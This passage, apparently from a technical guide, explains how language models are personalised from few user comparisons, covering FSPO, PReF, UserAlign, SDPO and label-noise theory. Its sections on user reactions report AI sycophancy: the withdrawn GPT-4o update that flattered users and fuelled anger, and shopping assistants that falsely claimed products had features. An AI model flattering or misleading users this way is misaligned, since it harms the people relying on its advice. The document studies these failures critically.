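In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user based on her comparisons, then uses both the comparisons and the description to answer her question. To train the model to write these descriptions, Singh and colleagues have it write several for a simulated user and prefer those closer in meaning to the true description. This raised the win rate to 90.3%, almost the same as the 90.9% from giving the untrained model the true description.

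One of the simulated users was a 53-year-old travel blogger who values compassion, creativity and long-term financial security. The model described her as someone who loves nature and cares more about human connection and personal growth than about wealth. This description left out the blog and seems to have got her attitude to money wrong, but when she asked about volunteering, the model sensibly suggested community gardens and conservation work. Another advantage of a written description over a list of weights is that the user can read and correct it.

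### Fifty people and eleven questions

FSPO won 87% of comparisons with simulated users, averaged over film and book reviews, explanations for different levels of education, and general questions. Singh and colleagues also tested it with 50 real people, recruited through the online service Prolific and divided evenly between genders and continents. Each participant labelled nine pairs, then chose between FSPO's answers and another model's for 11 new questions. FSPO won 68.2% of the time against the untuned Llama model and 72.3% against a model trained by SFT on the same dataset.

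Singh and colleagues kept the competing answers to about the same length, with the same plain formatting and the same number of suggestions, so participants couldn't simply have preferred longer or tidier text. But the researchers also chose the questions, which mostly asked for recommendations, and they describe the study as preliminary.

The study with real people did not include the strongest unpersonalised model, which was trained with ordinary IPO and no information about the user. With simulated users, that model beat the untuned Llama model 72.4% of the time, compared with 82.6% for FSPO, so much of FSPO's advantage over the untuned model came from preference tuning in general. The same may be true of FSPO's 68.2% win rate with real people, in which case their nine choices contributed less than the figure suggests.

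### The data behind a few comparisons

PReF's 28 volunteers each supplied 15 comparisons for fitting, but the base functions came from 8,400 simulated choices. All of FSPO's 1.378 million examples are synthetic. Its dataset for general questions, which Singh and colleagues used for the study with real people, has about 362,000 examples for training and development. At 67 cents per label, that many human comparisons would have cost about $243,000.

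The shared data mattered about as much as the user's own. FSPO's win rate with simulated users fell from 82.6% to 70.1% with only a tenth of the shared comparisons, and to 69.3% with two comparisons from the user instead of eight.

Simulated users also make unusually good training data. When a description didn't determine which of two answers a user would prefer, GPT-4o picked one at random and added a line to the description to explain the choice. This raised the consistency of repeated judgements from the equivalent of choosing the same answer about 66% of the time to about 97%. Singh and colleagues also showed every pair in both orders and discarded any where the choice changed. Real people change their minds, skim and have moods, so a win rate of 87% with simulated users is weaker evidence than it seems that the method would work for them.

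### What real people's recorded choices show

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, tested personal reward models on choices that real people had made. They used the original PRISM labels from 1,287 people, who averaged six conversations each, and comparisons of Reddit summaries by 40 annotators. Half of the people formed the shared pool, and the rest were treated as new users. Each new PRISM user supplied about three conversations for fitting, and each new Reddit annotator supplied 50 comparisons.

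The table shows how often each method predicted which answer a new user preferred. For the Reddit summaries, each person in the pool supplied 100 comparisons.

| Reward model | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 65.2% | 69.6% |

Cai and colleagues didn't test PReF, but they did test LoRe, which also fits personal weights to shared base functions. On PRISM, LoRe did worse than a shared model that ignores personal differences. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, uses the same kind of weighted sum. It learns starting weights that need only one small adjustment to suit a new user, and its training emphasizes the people it fits worst. Even so, it improved on the shared model by only one percentage point on PRISM and less than two on Reddit.

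This differs greatly from the results with simulated users, probably largely because of how researchers create those users. In Attributes, a user has exactly two traits, GPT-4o applies them faithfully, and the answers it compares were written to differ in such traits. PReF's advantage over a single shared reward model was much larger on Attributes (over 25% in win rate) than on the simulated PRISM users (around 10%), whose profiles come from real people. Real people also share many preferences, such as for correct answers over wrong ones, and a shared model already captures these.

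However, the small gains don't contradict the studies with volunteers. Most of the recorded pairs weren't written to bring out differences in taste, so even a perfect understanding of the user might not have changed many predictions. A system that writes new answers for a user can make those answers differ much more in the ways she cares about.

Singh and colleagues report that FSPO predicted 82.8% of new users' choices on PRISM, compared with 61.7% for a shared model. Nothing that Cai and colleagues tested did nearly as well. The difference between the two papers' results is hard to explain because the FSPO paper describes its test in only a few sentences. Cai and colleagues repeated their tests on 20 different divisions of the users, so their lower figures are safer to rely on for now.

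### Doing without other users' data

A developer without a pool of users can use UserAlign, which Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) present in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*. It starts afresh with every question. A model writes 20 answers, and the user compares pairs of them until UserAlign can pick her favourite. Each pair consists of the answer that currently looks best for her and the one that might still beat it by the most.

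UserAlign treats every choice as completely reliable. If she prefers one dinner suggestion to another, it discards all weights that would have ranked them the other way round. This narrows the possibilities much faster than the Bradley–Terry model, because that model allows for mistakes. But one careless click can rule out her real taste. If no weights fit all her choices, UserAlign falls back on its best overall estimate.

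Pădurean and colleagues paid 960 people to test the method on food questions and images. When people followed their own taste in food, UserAlign's pick beat the model's standard answer 79.2% of the time after five comparisons and 85.8% after ten. With randomly chosen pairs, the figures were 73.3% and 76.7%. Choosing the pairs carefully helped less for images, where the figures after 20 comparisons were 82.4% with chosen pairs and 79.2% with random ones.

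As a control, the study also tested a random food answer from the same 20, which won only 43.8% of the time, so the improvement came from selecting the right answer. Some of the improvement may have come from habit, since many people had probably already chosen the winning answer in an earlier comparison. The main drawback is that the user has to make up to ten comparisons to get one dinner suggestion, then start again for the next question. That may be worthwhile when choosing a logo, but few people would do it every day.

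*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) finds its base functions without data from other users. GPT-4o reads a questionnaire of at most about a hundred questions, each with three or four possible answers, and names 20 features in which the answers differ, such as humour. A small language model scores every answer on each feature from 1 to 5, and the user's choices determine a weight for each feature. FaST then trains a personal model on the model's own best answers, as ranked by the resulting reward.

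In tests with 50 to 64 questions per user, FaST predicted choices better than a reward model trained in full on the same data, with 75.3% accuracy against 72.0% for explanations and 69.4% against 63.9% for a fantasy game. Its accuracy for explanations held up with only 16 questions. However, GPT-4o simulated all 18 users. The explanation users differed only in level, length and tone, which are easy for a model to name, and a taste that nobody can put into words would be a much harder test.

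In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace the base functions with qualities that the developer defines in advance, such as clarity, and train a separate LoRA correction for each. Their method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging, uses the user's comparisons to decide how much of each correction to mix into her model. It starts from an equal mix and tracks how plausible every possible set of weights is. The final mix is the average of these sets, weighted by plausibility, rather than a single best set.

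After ten comparisons, simulated users already preferred the resulting model to the equal mix. But the method's range of plausible weights had hardly narrowed by then, or even after 25 comparisons. Both results are possible because a small step in roughly the right direction can improve a model while each of its 16 to 29 weights remains very uncertain. A service should therefore be careful about using these weights to tell a user what she likes.

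With 100 comparisons, training a separate model for each simulated user with DPO worked better than the mixed model. The judges preferred the DPO model's output 62% of the time for radiology summaries, 92% for image captions and 64% for stories. In FaST's tests, too, plain DPO on one user's answers came close to the best results. PReF's 25-fold saving may therefore be large partly because the personal reward models it was compared with, which needed over 500 comparisons, were an unusually inefficient way to train on one person's data. Someone willing to make 50 to 100 comparisons may not need a shared pool, though the evidence for this comes from simulated users, who don't lose interest in the task as real people can.

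Prompting was again competitive. Shen and colleagues had a language model turn the same 100 comparisons into a list of principles, which they added to the prompt of the equal mix. This worked slightly better than the personal mix for captions and stories, but much worse for radiology summaries. Such a prompt requires no per-user training, and the user can read it, as with FSPO's descriptions.

### Users unlike the pool

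PReF can only represent tastes that its base functions measure. If a user hates metaphors but nobody in the pool cared about them, none of the base functions will respond to metaphors, and her choices will look almost random. With many answers, her weights would settle near zero and she would get much the same text as anyone else. With only 15, the result could be worse, because if the answers without metaphors happened to be shorter, her weights would favor brevity.

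FSPO is more flexible because its model reads the full text of the comparisons, but its training also favours typical users. Singh and colleagues measured how often their simulated users disagreed and regenerated the data when the rate was too high, because a model can't transfer what it learns from one user to another if the two have nothing in common. They also balanced the real participants by gender and continent, two of the traits they had used to build the simulated users. Neither human study reports separate results for people with unusual tastes.

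Cai and colleagues measured how well each method predicted the choices of the tenth of new PRISM users it served worst. Their own method was right only about 38% of the time, and the others did worse, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. Much of this shortfall could be chance, because the test contained only about three conversations per person. If every user had 12 test comparisons and the model was right 65% of the time for each user, the unluckiest tenth would still average only about 40%.

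Accuracy also dropped sharply for the worst-served annotators in the Reddit data, and chance can't explain the drop because each annotator had well over a thousand test comparisons. Giving poorly served people extra weight in training hardly helped. On PRISM, it raised accuracy for the worst tenth of new users from 37.2% to 37.9%.

FaST can learn a person's taste from their choices even when they like none of the options, much as models can learn from Geng and colleagues' pairs of weak answers. One character in its fantasy game, Grog, is an aggressive half-orc barbarian, and most of the actions GPT-4o wrote were too polite for him. The actions he chose scored only 2.87 on a five-point scale for how well they suited him, compared with an average of 3.46 across all characters. After learning from these choices, FaST generated actions that scored 3.30. A judge preferred them to the ones he had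 chosen 70.7% of the time, a bigger improvement than for most characters. This worked because the 20 features could capture aggression. It would not have helped the user who hates metaphors unless GPT-4o had included metaphors among the features.

A service can check how well its model fits a new user by predicting her answers to a few more comparisons before she gives them. With only five comparisons, the check is rough, since random guessing would get at least four right 19% of the time. But if most of the predictions are wrong, the user is probably better off writing her own instructions or supplying a few texts she likes.

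## Using people's ordinary reactions as preference data

Most of the data so far came from people or models asked to write or compare answers. Users also complain, ask for a shorter version or press a thumbs-up button without being asked, and a service can collect these reactions for almost nothing. In one experiment, a model learned a simulated user's style from about 50 replies. But a reaction records whether the user liked an answer at the time, which isn't always the same as whether it helped. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model partly because of this difference.

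### Learning from the next message

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* presents self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which learns from whatever the user writes after the model's response. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or a no. The model answers, "Yes, water is wet," and she complains that she asked for one word. A model that reads her complaint can usually tell what was wrong, even though it contains no score or better answer.

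SDPO makes use of this ability. Write x for the conversation so far, y for the model's answer and o for the user's next message. The model calculates the probability of each token of its answer twice, once as usual and once with o added to the prompt as a hint about the future. For the token y_i, the training signal is

A_i = log( π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens) )

Training makes tokens with a positive A_i more probable and tokens with a negative A_i less probable. For example, if the complaint lowers the probability of continuing after "yes" from 0.6 to 0.1, A_i is log(1/6), or about −1.8, so the model learns to stop there.

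DPO also uses log-ratios, but it compares the tuned model with the reference model and needs two answers. SDPO compares the model with and without the user's reply, so one answer is enough. It also gives each word a value that shows whether to change it. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative values. When the next message was unrelated, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4, the values were close to zero and the model would have learned almost nothing.

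### Fifty replies from a simulated user

To test whether SDPO can adapt a model to one person, the researchers had Qwen3 4B summarise Reddit posts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. The larger Qwen3 8B played the user and judged the results. The trained model beat the untuned one more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% of the time after 200. Each update used 16 interactions, so reaching these results took only about 3 and 12 updates.

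In another run, the user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, and she now wanted detailed, professional text. The model quickly reversed what it had learned.

In the run mentioned earlier, Qwen3 8B learned three preferences in turn without forgetting. The simulated users disliked emojis, filler praise such as "Good question", and long lists with heavy formatting. Claude Haiku 4.5 played these users because smaller models were too unreliable. The three preferences are compatible, so learning them was easier than serving a user whose wishes conflict.

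The simulated users were instructed to reply briefly to every answer and to comment only on the preferences in their profile. Real users often say nothing or change the subject, so 50 interactions with a real person would probably contain much less feedback. The judge was also instructed to ignore factual correctness, so the win rates can't show whether the summaries became less accurate.

A simulated user who keeps saying what she wants could also put her preferences in a prompt. The researchers tested this by giving the untuned model her full profile, and SDPO did about as well as the prompted model or slightly better. SDPO is more useful for people who complain about individual answers but would never write out a list of their preferences.

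The researchers also used real conversations, though to improve the model in general rather than to fit it to individuals. They trained on about 50,000 user replies from 14,000 conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers to general requests, Qwen3 4B's win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1% and Qwen3 8B's from 49.3% to 51.9%. SFT on the logged answers instead lowered Qwen3 4B's win rate to 18.9%. This drop is unsurprising, since some of the answers came from an older model and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

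These conversations came from a collection selected because it contained feedback. With randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3 8B reached only 50.7% and got slightly worse at maths and coding. Real replies therefore contain a useful signal, but a weaker one than the simulated users gave.

SDPO can't distinguish useful complaints from harmful ones. If a user gets annoyed whenever the model corrects her, the model may learn to stop correcting her. According to the paper, training on users' replies can reward misleading answers in this way and needs additional safeguards.

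### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A thumbs-up contains even less information than a reply, because it doesn't show what was good about the answer. It also rates a single answer instead of comparing two. KTO can train a model on these ratings directly, and developers can also turn them into a reward for reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

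OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

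For example, suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.2 and 0.6. Adding the thumbs reward at half weight leaves the honest answer ahead, 1.1 to 1.0, but adding it at full weight puts the flattering answer ahead, 1.3 to 1.2.

OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't report training a version without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from that data. OpenAI says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the change. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, but it found no evidence that this happened broadly.

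OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the new model before release generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it required for a release measured sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users.

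The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model that learned to flatter from thumbs ratings will also do well on a test that counts them. The expert testers were more useful here because they were judging something other than user approval.

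Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to weigh long-term satisfaction much more heavily when using feedback.

### Approval before and after the outcome

Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a click, but Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *RLHS* how much difference it can make. They trained shopping assistants for customers who can't see a product's features and have to ask about them. A large language model played the customer and compared the service from two assistants. For one version of the training data, it chose the better service right after deciding what to buy. For the other, it first learned how the purchase had turned out, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer needed.

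Each version had 10,000 training pairs. Liang and colleagues used them to train two copies of Llama 3 8B with DPO, then tested both on 200 real people. Participants rated the assistant twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. They could then return the product, which the study counted as regret. The utility score is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

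| Measure | Trained on immediate choices | Trained on choices after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant. In other tests, models trained on immediate choices learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

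The simulated outcomes work as a remedy because they don't depend on what the assistant said. If an assistant leads a customer to expect an 8K television, the television's actual resolution stays the same. They suit shopping well because one fact determines whether the advice was good. The outcome of advice about a divorce would be much harder to simulate.

Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to search more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude for those that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by scripting messages to a partner word for word. The flagged interactions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which a user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users had acted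 on the model's advice or adopted its value judgements in ways they often regretted.

People can mark an answer down for misleading them only if they notice that it did. But ratings of single answers don't show that users would have preferred a flattering answer to a more careful one, because they saw only one. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, with 2,405 participants, that tested this. People preferred answers that validated their behaviour, although such answers made them less willing to repair a conflict.

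### How a slight preference for agreement can grow

A model should agree with a user who is right, so agreement isn't always flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore checked whether agreement was appropriate in three public datasets of human comparisons. People chose the more agreeable of two answers about 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, but only 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference concerned claims that deserved agreement.

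The datasets differed more when users made wrong moral claims. In Chatbot Arena, voters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, annotators chose it less often, by 2.3 points. Community Alignment recruited its annotators in five countries to study differences in values, while Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users of an open website. Chatbot Arena's data is therefore the closest to everyday reactions, and it also showed the strongest preference for answers that agreed with users who were wrong.

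A slight preference can have a large effect after training. Suppose that 10% of the reference model's answers are flattering, and that people prefer a flattering answer to an honest one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the flattering answer's reward is 0.2 higher. The formula for the ideal model then multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.2/β). When β is 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, and flattering answers rise from 10% to 45%. When β is 0.5, they rise only to 14%.

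Real training may stop long before it reaches the ideal model. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with an AI judge whose instructions emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness. They had selected 20 values that were likely to encourage flattery. Emphasising these values rather than suppressing them raised inappropriate agreement by 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps and by 3 points after 1,000.

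*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that training increases flattery when flattering answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers. It proposes a constraint that keeps the trained model from flattering more than the starting model and otherwise changes the usual result of training as little as possible.

### Whether fitting a model to one user makes this worse

A model trained on everyone's reactions has to satisfy people who disagree with each other, which limits how far it can go in agreeing with any one of them. That limit disappears when a model is trained on one person's reactions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured one possible harm by further training a reward model on each user's preferences. Its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20% with simulated users, whose tastes differed sharply,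 but stayed largely stable with five real annotators who had compared Reddit summaries. Because a reward model only scores answers, these results don't show how much less accurate a language model trained with it would become.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to draw out inappropriate agreement, with and without a paragraph describing the simulated user who sent them. The description increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A description of somebody else had little effect.

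Personal context seems to affect answers about facts less than answers about opinions and personal matters. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), it did not significantly change how often eight of nine models accepted a user's wrong answer to factual questions. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) did find that profiles and histories can distort factual answers, but its proposed remedy, FPPS, restored accuracy without making the answers less personal.

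None of these studies trained a language model on one person's reactions and then measured how much it flattered that person. The closest evidence on training comes from *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which found that fine-tuning for a warmer tone increased both errors and sycophancy. A company like Good Vibes Corp therefore has reason to test more than friendliness. But the effect of personal tuning probably depends on the person, since one of SDPO's simulated users disliked praise and taught the model to leave it out. A developer can check for sycophancy by having test users make false statements and comparing how often the model agrees before and after tuning.

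## What determines how many comparisons are needed

The cases so far range from nine comparisons for one person to several hundred thousand pairs for a general model. Theory explains much of this range. Each comparison supplies very little information, so a small dataset can work only if learning what people want takes little information. The model also has to produce the kind of answer people want often enough for them to choose it. However, the theory explains why one case needs more data than another much better than it predicts how many comparisons a new project will need.

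### What one choice can reveal

A choice between two answers provides at most one bit of information, so 15 choices have at most 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible outcomes. They can therefore distinguish at most that many kinds of user, no matter how the service picks its questions.

A written answer carries far more information than a comparison, which supplies at most one bit. For a given model π, the information in an answer y to a prompt x is −log₂ π(y | x), which is the SFT loss measured in bits. If the model gives every token of an email a probability of 1/4, each token carries two bits and a 100-token email carries 200. Four such emails carry 800 bits, more than 500 comparisons could supply. Most of those bits concern the emails' subject matter rather than the writer's style, so the totals aren't directly comparable. But if even a tenth of them concern style, the four emails supply 80 bits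 about it, the most that 80 comparisons could supply.

When the model wrote both answers in a preference pair, the pair provides at most one bit of information about the user, because only the label comes from her. If she wrote the chosen answer, as in DITTO, its text also provides information about how she writes.

Thinking Machines use a similar argument to explain why reinforcement learning works with very small LoRA corrections. SFT provides information in proportion to the number of tokens, while a reward for a finished answer provides roughly one bit, however long the answer is. If answers are thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning gets about a thousand times less information per token. In one experiment, a model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 maths problems, so the rewards provided about 320,000 bits. The smallest possible LoRA correction for Llama 3.1 8B has three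 million parameters, more than enough to store that information. The rewards came from checking the maths answers, but a preference label provides about the same amount of information.

Even three million parameters may be far more than such training needs. According to *TinyLoRA*, a summary of research at Meta, reinforcement learning on 13 parameters brought Qwen2.5 7B to 91% on GSM8K. The model was instruction-tuned, and Li measured its score at 75.8% before any further training. Thirteen numbers couldn't store much mathematics, but they were apparently enough to make the model use what it already knew more reliably.

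A system also needs more information about a user when her taste is rare. If it knows which tastes exist and how common they are, it needs three bits to identify a taste shared by one person in eight, and about 20 bits for one shared by one person in a million. Data from other users can therefore replace many of her own comparisons, but it helps least when she is unlike them.

### Label noise

People sometimes choose the answer they like less, because they misread it, get tired or hardly care. If a label matches the true preference with probability p, and both answers were equally likely to win beforehand, it carries

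bits per label = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a user's labels match their true preferences 75% of the time, each comparison can provide about 0.19 bits of information. Fifteen such labels can provide about 2.8 bits, enough to separate about seven kinds of user, compared with 32,768 if the labels had no errors.

| Labels that match the true preference | Bits per label | Labels that supply 15 bits |
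|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 15 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 28 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 80 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 520 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 2,100 |

These numbers are minimums, because they assume that no two questions overlap and that training uses every bit. They still show how much noise increases the number of comparisons needed. The consistency of Singh and colleagues' simulated users rose from 66% to 97%. If those figures measured agreement with a true preference, each label would carry about ten times as much information after the rise.

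Asking about the same pair again is an inefficient remedy for noisy labels. Suppose three labels for one pair are each right 75% of the time, independently. Their majority is right 84% of the time and carries 0.37 bits, while three such labels for three unrelated pairs carry 0.57 bits in total. Repeated labels are still useful for testing or for measuring label noise, but a developer with more prompts available should usually collect training labels for new pairs.

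Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user chooses the higher-reward answer 75% of the time when the gap in reward is 1.1, and a wider gap makes the labels less noisy. But a choice that everyone would make provides no information about an individual. The best pair is therefore one where the user has a clear preference that the system can't predict.

*Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) shows how much noise can slow learning in a simpler problem, finding the centre of a bell curve from pairs of numbers drawn from it. With the numbers from n pairs alone, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 times as many pairs make the estimate ten times as accurate. Suppose each pair also has a label showing which number is more probable, and therefore closer to the centre. If the labels are never wrong, each one shows which side of the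 pair's midpoint the centre is on and rules out every position on the other side. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so 100 times as many pairs make the estimate 100 times as accurate.

With Bradley–Terry noise, labels still help, but the error again shrinks only as 1/√n. The pairs that could best narrow down the centre's position have midpoints very close to it. The two numbers in such a pair are almost equally probable, so the label is almost a coin toss. The proof covers only certain families of distributions and doesn't extend to text. But a user choosing between two nearly equal drafts poses the same problem, since her choice would be very informative if it were reliable.

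### Counting the unknowns

A rule for how the number of comparisons should grow comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an answer, as in PReF once its base functions are fixed. Only the d weights are unknown. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, then with probability at least 1 − δ the most probable weights after n comparisons satisfy

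typical error ≤ C × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

The error here is the typical mistake in the predicted reward gap between two answers like those in the dataset. The constant C is larger when some answers can be far better than others, because people choose between such answers so predictably that their choices reveal little about the size of the gap.

Apart from the small term for δ, the error depends on d/n. A problem with 100 times as many unknowns needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy, and halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

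PReF's six base functions and 15 comparisons give a d/n of 0.4. Llama 3 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and a reward model can use the last token's numbers as its features. A developer who fits 4,096 weights from scratch needs 10,240 comparisons to reach the same d/n. Because C is unknown, we can't tell from the formula whether 15 or 10,240 comparisons are enough, but the ratio between them, about 683, is still informative.

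The rule also fits the style tasks in Ziegler et al., where four times as many picks brought almost no improvement. Four times the data should halve the error in the reward, but once the reward model reliably identifies cheerful sentences, a smaller error rarely changes which sentence it scores higher.

The assumption of fixed features usually fails in practice because training a reward model adjusts the whole network, including its features. Shenfeld and colleagues trained personal reward models with a little over 500 comparisons, whereas an 8B model would need billions if every parameter counted as an unknown. Pretraining has evidently left far fewer things to learn than there are parameters, but nobody can tell how many in advance. If the model lacks a feature it needs, as for the user who hates metaphors, more comparisons can't make up for it.

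The comparisons also have to cover the best answers. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible answers in which choosing the one with the highest estimated reward gives an expected reward at least 0.1 below the best possible, however many comparisons there are. An answer that people have rarely compared can get a high estimate by luck and then be chosen. Their solution, called pessimism, lowers the scores of answers unlike those in the data. The remaining error then depends on how well the comparisons cover the best answers. They see the usual practice of keeping a model close to its starting point as a rough form of pessimism, which gives beta another purpose when data are scarce.

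The same analysis supports PReF's method of choosing informative questions. Asking for rankings also yields more information per question. Picking the best of four answers provides up to two bits, while ranking all four provides up to 4.6, because there are 24 possible orders. Developers often split a ranking into pairs and train on those. Zhu and colleagues prove that this works but is less efficient, with enough data, than fitting the whole ranking at once. However, ranking takes longer than picking, and people struggle to compare more than a few answers.

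### Answers the model already writes

Comparisons can favour a kind of answer only if it appears among the options. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines coverage as the probability that a model gives to high-quality answers. It describes coverage as necessary and sufficient for success in further training and in drawing many answers and keeping the best. It finds that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, which is one reason pretraining is so useful when few labels are available.

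Coverage affects the number of comparisons needed because it changes how often the two answers a person compares differ in the wanted quality. If a share q of the model's answers have that quality and the two answers are drawn independently, the chance that exactly one of them has it is 2q(1 − q).

| Answers with the wanted quality | Pairs in which exactly one has it | Number among 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|
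| 50% | 50% | 250 |
| 10% | 18% | 90 |
| 1% | 2% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1 |

In the other pairs, the person has to choose on some other basis. This is probably why 500 labels on an untuned model's emails brought no improvement for one writer. Drawing more answers helps if something other than a person can sort through them. When q is 1%, a batch of 25 contains at least one good answer 22% of the time. If only a person can do the sorting, a few demonstrations can raise q first, which also reduces the cold-start problem.

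*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) tested how much the starting probability matters by using reinforcement learning to make models produce one exact film quotation. A program gave a reward only if the whole quotation appeared. In some runs, the researchers first used SFT to make the quotation more probable.

| Model | Quotation before training | Quotation after training |
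|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, after SFT | 14.04% | 98.7% |

The two rows for Qwen3 1.7B are the most useful because they compare the same model. A little SFT raised the starting probability from about one in 200 to one in seven, which changed the outcome from mostly failing to almost always succeeding. But a starting probability of a few per cent isn't always enough, as Qwen2.5 7B solved one competition maths problem 3.9% of the time before training and only 10.2% afterwards.

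When an AI judge also gave partial credit for any of five intermediate steps, the same model solved the problem 92.2% of the time. It combined steps it could already manage separately into solutions it would hardly ever have written in one go. Partial credit also brought Qwen3 1.7B to nearly 50% on the quotation.

This result complicates the common view, described in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model's existing successful behaviour more probable. Trained models do better than the original models when given only a few attempts, but the original models often catch up when given many. Clay and colleagues argue that this limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards. However, their partial credit was unusually good because they designed it for a single problem and tested the model on that problem.

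A comparison can help even when neither draft is what the user wants. Someone who wants a funny email may prefer a slightly playful draft to a stiff one. Once the model has learned from that choice, its next drafts may be more playful, and she can choose again. This works only if one of the drafts is already closer to what she wants. It suggests splitting a small number of comparisons across several rounds, so that later ones can build on earlier ones.

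### When judging is easier than writing

Training a reward model first often works better than applying DPO directly to the same comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains this by arguing that good outputs can be easier to recognise than to produce, as good jokes are for many people.

In theory, training a separate reward model first shouldn't reduce the number of comparisons needed. Swamy and colleagues prove that this leads to the same model as training the language model directly on the comparisons, if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the best solution. A reward model learns only from people's labels, so it can't add information about their preferences. Neither can new answers that the language model writes.

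One experiment compared two ways of using human comparisons to train models from Pythia, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. The first was ordinary DPO on the comparisons. The second used the same comparisons to train a reward model, which then scored 25 summaries of each post written by the language model. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring summaries formed a new pair for DPO. Both versions used the same starting model and training settings.

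Judged by GPT-4o, the version with new summaries had a win rate about 10 to 12 points higher at every dataset size tested. A round with new summaries also improved a model already trained with ordinary DPO, without any more human labels. Running ordinary DPO for twice as long didn't close the gap. Nearly tripling the number of posts for the new summaries barely helped, so the advantage didn't come simply from more training text.

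Swamy and colleagues think the reward model is easier to learn because it only has to give one score to a finished summary. DPO's reward is a sum over tokens, so DPO has to learn how promising every possible next word is. A simpler reward model needs fewer comparisons, and once it is trained, the language model can learn to write high-scoring summaries without more human feedback. In support of this, a much smaller reward model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the size of the language model.

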